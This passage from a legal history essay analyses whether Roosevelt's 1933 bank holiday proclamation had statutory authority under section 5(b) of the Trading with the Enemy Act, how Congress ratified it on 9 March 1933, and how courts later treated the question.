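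The Board's letter reached Hoover at half past one in the morning, and he replied angrily. He told Meyer that when the Board sent the letter, it already knew of Roosevelt's refusal and Mitchell's opinion, and knew that bankers in New York and Chicago were meeting with their governors. The governors had since closed the banks, which he said had accomplished "the major purposes which the Board apparently had in mind". He called the letter "neither justified nor necessary". He had a reasonable case about the commercial banks, but the governors' orders did nothing to protect the Reserve Banks' gold.

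On 5 March, officials from both administrations met at the Treasury with members of Congress and a group of bankers. They agreed on little except that there should be a holiday, and they based a new proclamation on the draft that Mitchell and Wyatt had prepared. Homer Cummings, Roosevelt's Attorney General, approved it with a few minor changes, and Roosevelt signed it that night.

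## Did the statute support Proclamation 2039?

Homer Cummings had little more than a day to review the order. He became Attorney General because Roosevelt's first choice, Senator Thomas Walsh of Montana, had died on 2 March, and he took the oath on the evening of Saturday 4 March. Roosevelt met his new cabinet straight afterwards and outlined his plan to close all the banks. The legal difficulty was whether Roosevelt could use the Trading with the Enemy Act, and lawyers came in to explain how he could. Roosevelt had signed the proclamation by 1 a.m. on Monday.

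### Cummings's approval

On Sunday Cummings attended the conference at the Treasury. Awalt recalled that the others there included Wyatt, whose memorandum had argued for the power, and Senator Glass, who had called it highly questionable. But Awalt misdated both the start of the holiday and the signing of the order, so his memory was not perfect.

Cummings approved the Hoover draft almost unchanged, and so accepted much the same legal argument that Mitchell had thought doubtful. The circumstances had changed more than the law. Roosevelt was now giving the order himself and had already called Congress into session.

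Cummings seems to have given his approval orally, since no written opinion on Proclamation 2039 has been found. A library catalogue lists a written opinion of 25 May on a later order, the Attorney General's *Executive order prohibiting hoarding of gold coin, gold bullion, and gold certificates* (1933), but Congress had rewritten section 5(b) by then. The earliest item in a volume of previously unpublished opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2013) dates from March 1934. This is weak evidence that he wrote none, because the office that kept those files did not exist until June 1933 and the volume's editors acknowledge gaps in the public record. A memorandum from the inauguration weekend may survive in an archive, but without one, the best guide to the government's legal theory is the proclamation.

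### The order beside the statute

Roosevelt quoted section 5(b) only as far as the word "currency" and replaced the rest with asterisks. The part he quoted gave the President power over foreign exchange and over "the export, hoarding, melting, or earmarkings" of gold, silver and currency. The omitted text covered transfers of credit, except those for purely domestic transactions, and transfers of debts and property between the United States and foreign countries, followed by the words "by any person within the United States".

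Some of the words that the proclamation omitted when quoting the Act would have helped Roosevelt. The power over foreign credits supported his ban on sending money abroad, and "any person" supported an order to state banks as well as national ones. But the exclusion of domestic credit badly weakened his case, and a banker who read only the proclamation would not have known about it. There is no evidence that the drafters meant to hide the exclusion. Lawyers often quote only the words they rely on, and Roosevelt claimed authority under the whole Act.

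The table compares the order with the statute as Congress had amended it in 1918.

| What Roosevelt ordered | Nearest words in section 5(b) | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| No export or earmarking of gold, silver or currency | Export and earmarking of the same things | Exact |
| No paying out of gold, silver or currency | Hoarding | Good if the customer would hoard it, arguable if not |
| No dealing in foreign exchange | "Any transactions in foreign exchange" | Exact |
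| No transfers of credit abroad | Transfers of credit, except purely domestic ones | Exact |
| No loans or discounts | None, unless the ban helps to prevent hoarding | Poor |
| No "other banking business whatsoever" | None, and the statute excluded domestic credit | Poor |
| Treasury may require banks to issue certificates or open special accounts | "By means of licenses or otherwise" | Weak |
| All banking institutions must obey | "Any person within the United States" | Good |

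The drafters probably knew about the exclusion. They specifically barred banks from transferring credits "to any place abroad", which the statute covered, but did not mention domestic transfers of credit. The order stopped those only through its general suspension of all banking transactions.

Roosevelt also gave two reasons for the holiday. One was to prevent hoarding and currency speculation, which matched the statute. The other was to allow time for "appropriate measures to protect the interests of our people", which did not match anything in section 5(b). Awalt's recollections suggest that this second purpose was important. On 4 March he estimated that about 2,200 of the 5,938 national banks could reopen immediately and meet every demand. Officials needed time to decide what to do with the others, but the statute had no provision for weak banks.

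### Use in peacetime

Critics of the order could point out that section 5(b) was part of a statute that Congress had passed under its war powers and later kept in force for reasons unrelated to banks. On this view, a President could not use it against American depositors in peacetime, just as he could not seize their patents.

Two courts later agreed with the critics. One was the Mississippi Supreme Court, in *Anthony v. Bank of Wiggins* (1938). A couple had borrowed $700 from the bank, and a trustee auctioned their 160-acre farm on the afternoon of 6 March 1933, hours after the bank learned of the proclamation. The bank's representative bought it for $75. The couple argued that the sale was void because Roosevelt had forbidden all banking business that day. The court upheld the sale, writing that "there was no authority in law" for such a proclamation until 9 March, and that Congress's later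 approval did not make illegal what the bank had done legally on 6 March.

This ruling dealt directly with the order as it stood before Congress acted, but its reasoning was thin. The judges relied on an editor's note in an annotated code that described the original Act as limited to the World War, although Section 5(b) contained no such limit. They did not mention that Congress had expressly kept the Act in force, or discuss the word "hoarding". Their reading of a federal statute did not bind the federal courts.

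The other ruling was *United States v. Briddle* (1962), from the United States District Court for the Southern District of California. The government had charged two men with illegally holding gold bullion, and Judge William Mathes dismissed the charges because the emergency of 1933 had ended long before. In recounting the history, he called the bank holiday "clearly unauthorized", since there was no war and the Constitution gives the President no general emergency power, but he did not need to decide that point. He also quoted section 5(b) as Congress had passed it in 1917, without the word "hoarding", so he did not consider the words Roosevelt relied on most.

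Roosevelt's defenders could answer that Congress had limited other parts of the Act to wartime, but not the main powers in section 5(b). The U.S. Supreme Court had also ruled in 1923, in *Commercial Trust Co. v. Miller*, that neither the end of the fighting nor the formal peace had ended the Act, and that Congress, not judges, should decide how long it lasted.

That decision refuted Glass's suggestion that the Act had lapsed. It did not settle whether the Act could be used for every purpose, because the case was about handing property over to the alien property custodian, which was unfinished business from the war. The Congressional Research Service takes the narrower view of the 1917 Act and writes that Congress amended it on 9 March after recognizing "the limitations of the legal authority" that Roosevelt had cited. But legislators also amend statutes to remove doubt, so the amendment does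 not prove that the power was missing.

### From hoarding to all banking

Even if section 5(b) applied in peacetime, Roosevelt still had to explain how a power over hoarding let him stop loans and payments by check. Section 5(b) let the President "prohibit" hoarding "by means of licenses or otherwise", which left him some choice of method. The best explanation was that no narrower measure would stop hoarding. A bank clerk could not tell which customers meant to hide the money they withdrew. If some banks stayed open, depositors could move their balances there by check and then withdraw cash. A new loan would also create a deposit that the borrower could withdraw in gold or notes.

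Events in Detroit supported this argument, because closing one weak institution there would have shifted the run to the next. On 13 February, officials asked Henry Ford to help save the Union Guardian Trust Company. He refused, and said he would withdraw his deposits from the First National Bank of Detroit if the trust company did not open the next day. Awalt put those deposits at $25 million, although the Ford historians Allan Nevins and Frank Ernest Hill give $18 million. Awalt decided that he could not let Detroit's two large national banks open, because Ford would withdraw his money before everyone else. The Governor then closed all the state's banks.

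But a company that moves its deposits to a safer bank is not hoarding. The Detroit example shows why officials might close every bank to stop runs, but the statute gave no power over runs as such. Awalt distinguished 1933 from the panic of 1907, which he described as a shortage of money. He wrote that in 1933 the question was also whether the banks' assets were sound.

The argument that partial measures would have failed has a more serious problem. Roosevelt had already forbidden every bank to pay out gold or currency. As long as banks obeyed, neither a customer who paid his grocer by check nor the grocer could withdraw cash, so the ban on domestic checks added little protection against hoarding. It might still have helped if some banks broke the rules, or if the government planned to allow withdrawals again before it had sorted the sound banks from the weak ones.

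The order even stopped banks from taking ordinary deposits without the Treasury's permission, although someone who deposits cash kept at home is doing the opposite of hoarding. Roosevelt let the Treasury set up special accounts for such money, which suggests that he saw the problem. Officials had a sensible reason for the restriction, since a weak bank might lose new deposits along with the old ones, but that reason again concerned the soundness of banks rather than hoarding.

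In 1947 President Truman separated the ban on hoarding from the bank closure. He released Federal Reserve member banks from the 1933 orders but still forbade all banks to pay out gold without permission or to let customers withdraw "any currency for hoarding", according to Federal Reserve correspondence collected in Carpenter (1952). This shows that lawyers could write a hoarding ban that left banks open, but not that such a ban would have worked in a panic.

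Only one of the court cases favored Roosevelt on this point, and only weakly. In *Kullman & Co. v. Woolley*, a 1936 federal appeals case, Judge Sibley considered whether a national bank in Natchez, Mississippi, had unlawfully favored a depositor by paying it during the March holidays. According to a summary of the decision in a case note to the U.S. Code's *Ratification of acts of President and Secretary of the Treasury*, before Congress approved the order "it was assumed" that a proclamation against hoarding cash had good support in federal law and that banks had to comply. This is useful evidence of how people understood the order, but an assumption is not a ruling on a disputed point, and the note mentions cash, not loans or checks.

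### The exclusion of domestic credit

An ordinary check from one Chicago business to another clearly falls within the exclusion of purely domestic credit. Congress kept that exclusion when it added "hoarding" in 1918. Critics could argue that Congress had considered what the President should control inside the country, and had given him power over gold, silver and currency but not domestic credit.

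The government's best reply was that the exclusion limited the power over transfers of credit but not the separate power over hoarding. On that reading, the President could use the hoarding power to stop domestic checks if doing so was a reasonable way to prevent hoarding.

This reply works for cash. A depositor who withdraws $500 in notes is receiving currency, so the exclusion does not apply. The reply is much weaker for checks, because it would let the President regulate under one item what Congress had expressly excluded from the next. Almost any domestic transfer could eventually lead to a cash withdrawal, so the exclusion would protect almost nothing. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect.

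Loans were also a problem for the government. If a new loan counted as a transfer of credit, a loan between people in the same town fell within the exclusion. If it did not, no item in section 5(b) mentioned loans. Either way, the government had to rely on the statute's reference to hoarding.

### State banks outside the Federal Reserve

The case for applying the order to state nonmember banks began with the words "any person within the United States". American law ordinarily treats a company as a person, and section 5(b) did not distinguish between federal and state charters. There was also a practical reason to include these banks, because they held the same gold coin and paper notes as national banks, and the Federal Reserve could not protect its gold if depositors could withdraw it through thousands of other institutions.

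Congress's constitutional power over money supported this reading. In *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869), the Supreme Court upheld a heavy federal tax on paper money issued by state banks, partly because Congress could protect the national currency. A state charter therefore did not put a bank beyond federal control in monetary matters.

But regulating currency is different from running a bank's whole business. The argument was much easier to make for national banks, as the Third Circuit's *Smith v. Witherow* (1939) shows. The receiver of the First National Bank of Darby, Pennsylvania, had sued the estate of a shareholder, who under federal law was liable for some of the failed bank's debts. The executors replied that the government had ruined a solvent bank by closing it. The judges rejected this, calling the closure "a reasonable step" in the emergency. They stressed that national banks were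 instruments of the federal government and that Congress could forbid their business altogether. Neither was true of a savings bank chartered by Iowa.

*Smith* also did not settle whether Roosevelt had authority on 6 March. The judges relied on section 5(b) as Congress amended it three days later, and on other parts of the new Act. The Darby bank had in any case closed to existing depositors on 20 February, before any federal order.

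In the Mississippi foreclosure case, the bank's lawyer attacked the order partly because it affected state banks, telling the Mississippi Supreme Court that the 1917 Act gave the President no peacetime authority over them. He said Roosevelt and his advisers must have known this, because they asked Congress for more power. That inference was too strong, since an official who thinks he probably has the authority may still want Congress to remove the doubt.

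Later federal measures are also ambiguous. The express closing power that Congress enacted on 9 March, now in the code as *Emergency limitations and restrictions on business of members of Federal Reserve System*, names only member banks. Congress may have left out nonmember banks to avoid a constitutional dispute. But on the same day it amended section 5(b) to cover banking institutions "as defined by the President", which could include nonmember banks. Roosevelt removed all nonmember banks from the closure orders on 30 December 1933, as Truman recalled in the Truman Library's *Amending proclamations March 6 and March 9 1933 and executive order*. The orders had covered those banks for almost ten months, so their removal is little evidence that his lawyers had suddenly found the orders unlawful.

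### Three transactions on 7 March

The legal argument changes with the kind of banking, as three imaginary customers illustrate. All three come to a bank on Tuesday 7 March, the second day of the holiday, and the Treasury's exceptions cover none of their needs.

A customer asks a large New York bank for $10,000 in gold coin, planning to keep it in a box at home. This is clearly hoarding, and section 5(b) named both hoarding and gold coin. The exclusion of domestic credit does not apply, because the customer wants metal. If the bank has a federal charter, the dispute about state banks does not apply either. The customer's only strong argument is that the President could not use the Act in peacetime.

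The government's case would be a little weaker against a depositor who wanted gold coin to pay a debt that his contract made payable in gold, because he would be spending the coin rather than hoarding it. But a President who may regulate hoarding through licenses can reasonably require people to show why they need gold before a bank pays it out.

Suppose an importer asks the same bank to pay £1,000 to a cloth manufacturer in London. Official trading in dollars had stopped there and in Paris, but Time's *The Presidency* reports that unofficial traders quoted $3.65 to the pound, so the payment would cost him about $3,650. If the bank buys pounds, it is dealing in foreign exchange, which section 5(b) covered without requiring proof of hoarding.

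The importer has a slightly better argument if the bank pays in dollars. The bank could reduce his balance and add $3,650 to an account that the manufacturer's London bank keeps in New York. Nobody buys pounds and no gold leaves the vault. He could argue that the transfer was wholly domestic because both entries took place in New York. The government would reply that he was paying a foreign seller for foreign goods, so the credit did not relate "solely" to a transaction inside the United States. The government would probably win, but it would be relying on the power over credit transfers, which Roosevelt had left out of his quotation. The payment also had less to do with Roosevelt's stated aim of preventing the export, hoarding or earmarking of gold and currency.

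For example, a state savings association in Iowa that is outside the Federal Reserve could lend a homeowner $1,500 for a new roof and pay the builder by check, which he deposits at a bank in the same town. No gold or currency changes hands, and no foreigner takes part. To justify blocking this loan under the statute, the government would have to argue that the builder might later withdraw the money and hide it, but the proclamation already prevented him from withdrawing anything.

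All four objections apply here. The country was at peace, nobody was hoarding, the credit was domestic, and the lender had no federal charter. The government could at least rely on the statute's words about currency if the homeowner asked for the loan in cash, but it had very little to rely on if the loan was paid by check. State law might still have stopped the loan. Awalt remembered that Governor Clyde Herring of Iowa agreed to a bank holiday as soon as Federal Reserve officials asked him, in the early hours of 4 March. If Herring's order covered savings associations, the homeowner would have had to wait even if a federal judge held Roosevelt's order invalid.

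### If a court had ruled against the order

A judge could have enforced the proclamation's bans on gold and foreign exchange while refusing to enforce its ban on domestic loans. The criminal penalties in section 16 would not have applied to any part he found invalid, so an Iowa lender could have admitted making such a loan and still escaped punishment.

Depositors could also have sued. A bank normally has to pay its depositors on demand. A bank that refused on 7 March would have cited the President's order as its defense, which would have been weak if the order was invalid. Most customers lost only a few days' interest, which was hardly worth a lawsuit. A business that missed a deadline because its bank would not honor a check might have claimed much more. The most dangerous claims would have come from large holders of dollars who demanded gold from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, but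 the statute gave the government its best defense against those claims.

A ruling against Roosevelt would not have canceled the governors' closures or any matching limits the Comptroller had put on national banks, so many banks would still have had an excuse, but the Reserve Banks would not.

The cases that reached the courts arose from disputes over land and contracts rather than simple claims by depositors. In Mississippi, a bank attacked the order to keep a farm, and its borrowers defended the order. In *Bailey v. Orange Nat. Bank*, a failed bank's receiver argued that the presidential closure had removed the officers' power to bind the bank to contracts. An order of doubtful legality could therefore unsettle land sales and contracts years later, even though almost nobody had challenged it at the time. The Mississippi judges thought that banks had generally obeyed out of "a commendable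 spirit of co-operation".

### How far the authority went

Roosevelt had the slightly stronger case for using the Act in peacetime. The evidence of what Congress expected in 1917 was against him, but Congress had kept the Act in force and had not made war a condition for using section 5(b). The Supreme Court had also left it to Congress to decide how long the Act would last. A judge could reasonably have disagreed with Roosevelt, so Mitchell's phrase "color of authority" was fair.

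The power over hoarding covered a short ban on paying out gold and currency, even to customers who were not hoarding, since banks could not tell them from hoarders. It did not cover a halt to all banking, because once cash withdrawals were forbidden, a ban on loans and checks did too little to prevent hoarding, and a ban on ordinary deposits worked against that aim.

The clearest defect in the order was that it stopped ordinary domestic checks, which Roosevelt could do only by ignoring the statute's exclusion of domestic credit. The exclusion did not cover gold, cash or payments abroad.

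State nonmember banks were probably subject to the same rules on gold, currency and foreign exchange as national banks. But the government had no good statutory basis for stopping their local lending, and would have faced a serious constitutional argument that such lending was a matter for the states.

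## Congress approves the closure, 9 March 1933

Congress met at noon on Thursday 9 March, twelve hours before the bank holiday was due to expire. Roosevelt sent a short message asking for control over the banks and authority to reopen the sound ones and reorganize the others. He did not mention the 1917 Act or ask Congress to approve what he had done since Monday. But the bill that Democratic leaders introduced that afternoon, which became the Emergency Banking Act, approved those actions in its first section.

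### Passage in one day

The new House of Representatives first had to elect a Speaker, swear in its members and settle a dispute over a seat from Maine. According to the Congressional Record (1933), the Democratic floor leader, Joseph Byrns, then asked for unanimous consent to debate the bill for forty minutes, with no amendments. A single objection would have blocked the request, but nobody objected. Bertrand Snell, the Republican leader, said that as far as he knew the bill was not in print. He agreed anyway, saying that the house was burning down and the President had said how to put out the fire.

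Most members learned what was in the bill by listening to a clerk read it. Robert Luce, a Massachusetts Republican who had worked on banking questions for years, said he could not advise his colleagues on it. Four hours earlier he had submitted his own bill to let banks issue preferred stock, unaware that the administration's bill already did so. The House passed the bill without a roll call, so there is no count of votes against it. Senator Glass said that evening that the House had passed it "almost if not unanimously".

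In the Senate, Duncan Fletcher of Florida, the chairman of the banking committee, had introduced an identical bill and asked the committee to report on it within an hour if it could. Senator Peter Norbeck of South Dakota warned that by framing important banking legislation in an hour, "we are liable to get ourselves in trouble". The Congressional Record shows that some copies had been printed confidentially for the committee, but the Democratic leader, Joseph Robinson of Arkansas, could not get enough of them for the other senators. Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan complained that he had to vote on a plan he had first seen two hours before.

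The Senate took up the House's version and had passed it by 7:30 p.m., by 73 votes to 7. William Borah, Robert La Follette and Gerald Nye were among the seven. Roosevelt signed the bill an hour later.

### The objections

Most of the criticism was about banking policy. Huey Long of Louisiana argued that the bill would rescue the large banks and leave about 14,000 state banks to fail. He proposed letting the President admit any state bank to the Federal Reserve System with the bank's consent. The Senate rejected the amendment without a recorded vote. Later that month, however, Steagall, the bill's sponsor in the House, brought forward a separate bill to let the Federal Reserve lend directly to state banks. La Follette expected the strong banks to use government credit to buy up the weak ones cheaply. In the House, Louis McFadden of Pennsylvania called the bill passed on 9 March "a dictatorship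 over finance".

Several senators disliked the powers in the bill but voted for it. Tom Connally of Texas said it contained "grants of powers which I never before thought I would approve" in peacetime. Glass, who had called the use of the 1917 Act highly questionable six days earlier, urged senators to pass the bill without amendments. He still thought the new hoarding offense was badly defined, and said a senator who had drawn his salary a few days before and kept it in his pocket might count as a hoarder.

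Debate on the legality of the closure itself lasted only a few minutes. Glass told the Senate that some of its members were inclined to think most of the proclamations "invalid and unconstitutional". Alben Barkley of Kentucky said there might be some question whether Roosevelt had the power to close state banks. Long replied, "Whether he had the power or not it has been done."

Glass, Barkley and Long all voted for the bill. If the Senate had rejected it, the holiday would have lapsed at midnight with no plan for reopening the banks. The large majority is therefore good evidence that senators wanted an orderly reopening, but we can infer little from it about whether they thought the President had acted lawfully on Monday.

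### Section 2 rewrites the power

Congress replaced all of section 5(b). The new text, printed in *Public Laws of the Seventy-Third Congress of the United States of America* (1933), let the President use the power in wartime "or during any other period of national emergency declared by the President". Congress kept his authority over foreign exchange, gold, silver and currency, and added power over "transfers of credit between or payments by banking institutions as defined by the President".

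The Emergency Banking Act removed the exclusion of purely domestic credit, which Congress had kept in 1918. The President could therefore stop a check between two firms in the same city without arguing that the money might be hoarded.

The next table sets the main doubts about Proclamation 2039 beside the provisions that Congress enacted three days later.

| Doubt about the original authority | New provision | How far it settled the doubt |
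|---|---|---|
| Could the President act in peacetime? | Section 2: any national emergency he declares | Fully |
| Could he stop domestic checks? | Section 2: credit transfers between banks and payments by banks | Fully |
| Could he stop domestic loans? | Section 2: payments by banks | Mostly, since a bank normally has to pay out a loan |
| Could he stop ordinary deposits? | Section 4: any banking business | For Federal Reserve members only |
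| Could he close banks because they were unsound? | Section 4: deposits taken "on an unsound or unsafe basis" | For Federal Reserve members only |
| Did the power reach state nonmember banks? | Section 2: banks "as defined by the President" | As a matter of wording, but not of constitutional power |

Congress also added a criminal penalty to section 5(b), with the same maximum fine and prison term as section 16 of the 1917 Act, so prosecutors no longer needed section 16.

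### Section 4 closes member banks directly

Section 4 created a separate power that did not depend on gold, currency or hoarding. During any emergency period that the President proclaims, no member bank of the Federal Reserve System may do "any banking business" except as the Secretary of the Treasury allows, with the President's approval. Violations carried the same maximum penalties, and each day counted as a separate offense.

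Once the President proclaims the emergency period, the statute itself closes the member banks. The Treasury decides which of them may reopen, and on what terms. The holiday had worked the same way since Monday, but the prohibition now came from an act of Congress.

Section 4 had no expiry date and did not define an emergency. Senator Thomas Gore of Oklahoma thought the whole bill should lapse at the end of the session, so that Congress would have to pass something better considered, but he did not get his way. The power is now in section 95 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code. President Truman cited it and section 5(b) in 1947, when he released member banks from the old orders. In 1980 Congress added a narrower power, which lets the Comptroller of the Currency declare a legal holiday for national banks in a state, or part of one, after a natural disaster, a riot or another emergency.

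Congress left nonmember banks out of section 4 because the bill's drafters and the committee believed Congress "could not regulate or coerce State banks", according to a telegram from Gore printed in the Record. Senator David Reed of Pennsylvania said much the same about the internal affairs of any state-chartered company. Glass went further and assured the Senate that every state bank could open at daybreak if its state allowed it, and that neither the President nor Congress could stop it.

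Glass was wrong about what would happen. That evening Roosevelt extended the whole of Proclamation 2039, which covered nonmember banks. A Treasury order of 11 March authorized those banks to resume business from 13 March. Until then, Roosevelt had to rely on section 5(b), in which Congress had just let him define "banking institutions" himself. Senators who believed Glass's prediction had voted for a broader power than they realized.

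### What the amendments show about the original text

The new wording of section 5(b) follows the proclamation closely, evidently because the drafters knew where Roosevelt's authority was weak. He had declared a national emergency, defined "banking institutions" and stopped payments by them. Three days later Congress authorized the President to do each of those things.

Steagall's explanation to the House also suggests that the 1917 Act did not already give the President these powers in peacetime. He said that section 2 gave the President the powers of the Act "regardless of whether or not the country is involved in war", which would have been unnecessary if the President already had them in peacetime.

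But other members took the opposite view or were unsure. Henry Rainey of Illinois, the new Speaker, told the House that the government had been forced to use a wartime measure which, "fortunately for us, has never been repealed". Reed told the Senate that the Act was "of doubtful validity", because nobody knew whether Congress had repealed it in the resolution that ended the war with Germany in 1921. He voted for the bill to remove that doubt, but the Supreme Court had already ruled in 1923 that the resolution did not repeal the Act.

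A court deciding what section 5(b) meant on 6 March would give much more weight to the section's words than to Congress's approval three days later. Members of Congress in 1933 had no special knowledge of what their predecessors meant in 1917 and 1918, and most had not had time to read the bill in front of them.

Some of the changes are better evidence than others. The reference to national emergencies could have just confirmed what the old text allowed, because that text had not required a war. The removal of the exclusion for domestic credit is much harder to explain as a clarification, because it gave the President a power that Congress had expressly denied him.

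### How Congress can approve an act after the fact

Congress could ratify Roosevelt's order without deciding whether he had acted lawfully. Ratifying an order means approving it afterwards so that the law treats it as authorized from the start. The idea comes from the law of agency. If an employee buys a truck for a company without permission, the company can accept the purchase and is then bound by it as if it had given permission beforehand. Courts treat Congress like the company and the official like the employee.

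The most famous example is the *Prize Cases* (1863). In April 1861, while Congress was in recess, President Lincoln blockaded the ports of the seceding states, and the navy captured ships that broke the blockade. In August, Congress approved the military orders he had given since taking office on 4 March. The owners of four captured ships and their cargoes argued that the blockade had been unlawful when the navy seized their property. The Supreme Court ruled against most of the claims by five votes to four.

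The Prize Cases (1863) give Roosevelt only limited support, because the majority held mainly that Lincoln could order a blockade under his own powers in a civil war. It added that if he had needed authority from Congress, a later statute supplied it retroactively. The four dissenters did not accept that Congress could validate the earlier captures. Roosevelt had no comparable power of his own over banks, so he would have had to rely on the argument about the later statute, which the majority did not need to decide the case.

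*United States v. Heinszen* (1907) is more useful, because the Court had already found the original act unlawful. American officials in the Philippines had kept collecting customs duties on goods from the United States after the islands became American territory, and the Court ruled that they had no authority to do so. Congress responded in 1906 by approving the collections, after the importers Heinszen & Co. had already sued for their money. The Court held that the approval still defeated the claim.

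In *Mattingly v. District of Columbia* (1878), the Court had reasoned that if Congress could have authorized a city board's work in advance, it could also approve that work afterwards. Denying Congress the power to approve it afterwards would have little point, since Congress could usually reach the same result by passing a new law. The case began when property owners in Washington challenged the charges that the board had imposed on them for street improvements. Congress had since passed a law for revising and correcting the charges, which the Court read as confirming them.

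Congress can approve an executive action without saying so explicitly. During the Civil War, the Treasury charged traders four cents a pound for permission to bring cotton out of the South. In *Hamilton v. Dillin*, the Supreme Court upheld the charge on several grounds, one of which was that Congress had confirmed the Treasury's rules in a later statute that dealt with the fees. In *Swayne & Hoyt v. United States* (1937), shipping companies argued that the Secretary of Commerce had no authority over their rates because Roosevelt had improperly transferred it to him from another agency. The Court answered that Congress had since accepted the transfer in legislation.

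Section 1 of the Emergency Banking Act was unusually direct. Congress named the power the President had used, gave the date from which it was approving his acts, and declared them "approved and confirmed."

### The limits of ratification

Congress can ratify only what it could have authorized. Its approval could therefore cure a lack of statutory authority for the closure, but not a lack of constitutional power. This limit mattered little for gold, foreign exchange or national banks, over which Congress had ample power. It mattered more for small state banks that lent only locally. Several senators believed the Constitution left that lending to the states. If they were right, Congress could not have authorized Roosevelt to stop it, and so could not ratify his doing so.

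In *Mattingly* the Court also said that ratification must not interfere with rights that others had acquired in the meantime. Exactly which rights this protects is unclear. Heinszen & Co. lost its claim for money that the government had taken unlawfully. But in *Forbes Pioneer Boat Line v. Board of Commissioners* (1922), the Court refused to let Florida cancel a boat company's claim to recover canal tolls that officials had collected without authority.

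The protected right is clearer in the Mississippi foreclosure case. If the sale on 6 March was valid, the bank already owned the farm when Congress acted. A depositor who lost a day's use of his account had a weaker claim, because he was complaining that a bank had obeyed the government, and Congress could fairly protect the bank for doing so.

The firmest limit is that the Constitution forbids Congress to pass an *ex post facto* law, one that punishes conduct that was not a crime when it took place. The majority in the *Prize Cases* rejected the shipowners' complaint about retroactive approval but said that the same complaint might have some weight in a criminal trial.

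Suppose a bank president in Ohio cleared ordinary local checks without permission on Wednesday 8 March and again on Friday 10 March. The government could prosecute him for Friday's checks under the new section 5(b), or under section 4 if his bank was a Federal Reserve member. To prosecute him for Wednesday's checks, it would have to prove that Roosevelt already had authority to stop them under the old text. If Roosevelt lacked that authority, the banker had broken no valid order on Wednesday, and Congress could not make him a criminal a day later. A banker who had knowingly paid out gold to a hoarder on Wednesday would be easier to prosecute, because the old text covered hoarding and the government would not need the ratification.

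Senator Henrik Shipstead of Minnesota asked whether the bill would reach people who had already sent their money abroad. Senator Robinson of Arkansas answered that the hoarding penalties applied only to future acts and that he did not believe Congress could make them retroactive. Congress's approval therefore added no legal force to Proclamation 2039's threat of prison for the three days before the approval.

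### "Pursuant to the authority conferred"

In section 1, Congress approved the orders of the President and the Secretary of the Treasury "pursuant to the authority conferred" by section 5(b). Read literally, this wording is puzzling because it covers only orders that section 5(b) authorized, which were already valid and did not need approval. An order that went beyond section 5(b), such as the ban on domestic checks, needed approval but would not get it.

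Congress had avoided this problem in 1861 and 1906 by declaring that the acts in question would have the same effect as if it had authorized them beforehand. The drafters of 1933 used less clear wording, probably because they were working through the night.

One solution is to read the phrase as a label for the orders that Roosevelt had issued in the name of section 5(b), which Congress then approved whether or not he had interpreted the section correctly. Steagall's remarks to the House support this reading. He said that the first provision "validates and maintains the authority exercised by the President" in the proclamation of 6 March. Members knew which order they were approving, and it cited only section 5(b).

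Reed offered another solution during the Senate debate. He said that section 2, which rewrote section 5(b), "would have authorized all that President Roosevelt has done", and that Congress was ratifying acts that would have been valid had section 2 been in effect. The test was therefore whether an order fitted the new text. Section 1 refers to section 5(b) "as amended", which can include the amendment made by section 2. The wording doesn't fit this reading perfectly, because section 2 itself uses "as amended" to describe the text it was replacing.

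On Reed's reading, the approval covered domestic checks and almost all loans, since the new section 5(b) included payments by banks. He exaggerated slightly when he said that it covered everything. Roosevelt had also stopped banks from accepting ordinary deposits, and a bank that takes in a farmer's cash is neither making a payment nor transferring credit to another bank. Section 4 could have covered the deposit ban for member banks, but Congress did not make that section retroactive. On Reed's test, the legality of the ban on ordinary deposits at nonmember banks between 6 and 9 March remained doubtful.

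Either reading is better than the literal one, which would make the approval of past acts pointless. A court would very probably have held that Congress ratified the bank closure, with at most a few small exceptions and subject to the constitutional doubt about state banks.

### Approving acts not yet taken

Congress also approved orders that the President might issue "hereafter". Senator Arthur Robinson of Indiana, a Republican, objected that Congress would "practically abdicate all authority" if it confirmed in advance everything that the President and the Treasury might do. He suggested striking out the words "or hereafter".

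George Norris of Nebraska said the phrase had shocked him too when he first read it. He had then noticed that any future order would still have to come under section 5(b), so the provision was not as bad as it looked. Reed called the phrase "surplusage", meaning that it added nothing, and said the approval would have no effect if Roosevelt went beyond section 5(b). Robinson dropped the matter, and the phrase stayed in.

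Reed was right in substance. Congress can ratify only acts that have already happened. When it approves future acts, it is delegating power, and the Supreme Court had held in *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928) that Congress must then give the official an "intelligible principle" to follow. A promise to approve whatever a President might do in an emergency would contain no such principle. Section 5(b) at least listed the kinds of transactions he could control.

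Section 1 approved future orders as well as past ones, which is another reason to prefer Reed's reading to the view that the words about authority only identified orders citing section 5(b). If Roosevelt had closed the steel mills in April and cited section 5(b), that view would mean Congress had approved the order a month before he wrote it. The order would have failed Reed's test, because the new section 5(b) gave him no power over steelmaking. Reed's test works for both past and future orders, so the phrase can have the same meaning for both.

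The Congressional Research Service describes section 1 as both retroactive and prospective approval, and notes that Congress never repealed it. Some Americans in the militia movement concluded from this that the country was still under emergency rule. But section 1 gave the President no power beyond that in section 5(b), which Congress later restricted to wartime. The editors of the U.S. Code reprinted the approval as *Section 95b* (2013) and replaced the reference to the 1917 Act with one to section 95a, where they had placed section 5(b). A President who relied on the word "hereafter" today would still need authority under the restricted section 5(b).

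## The power in the courts and its rewriting, 1933 to 1977

The U.S. Supreme Court never decided whether Roosevelt could lawfully close the banks on 6 March 1933, and no lower federal court seems to have decided it either. The Mississippi Supreme Court did, in its 1938 foreclosure case, and found no authority for the order before 9 March. The court could have avoided the question by holding that the foreclosure sale was not banking business, since a trustee had conducted it. Instead, the judges assumed for the sake of argument that it was banking business and ruled on the President's power.

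The Third Circuit came closest to upholding the closure, in the Darby bank case of 1939. According to the case notes in the annotated U.S. Code, the court held that the approval clause of 9 March and the new powers over banks were constitutional, but it did not decide whether the old text was enough to authorize the closure.

Other judges took the order for granted and argued about its meaning. *Dehne v. Mine Safety Appliance Co*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in 1938, concerned a company that had withdrawn $12,517.08 for its payroll from a closed bank in Wilkinsburg, Pennsylvania. The bank paid the money on 9 and 16 March, believing that the Treasury's exception for wages allowed it. The bank never reopened, and its other creditors had received only 75 percent of what it owed them, so the receiver sued the company for the difference. The court ruled for the receiver,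 holding that the exception was meant for banks that could have carried on if not for the holiday, and did not excuse a failing bank from the ordinary law against favoring one creditor.

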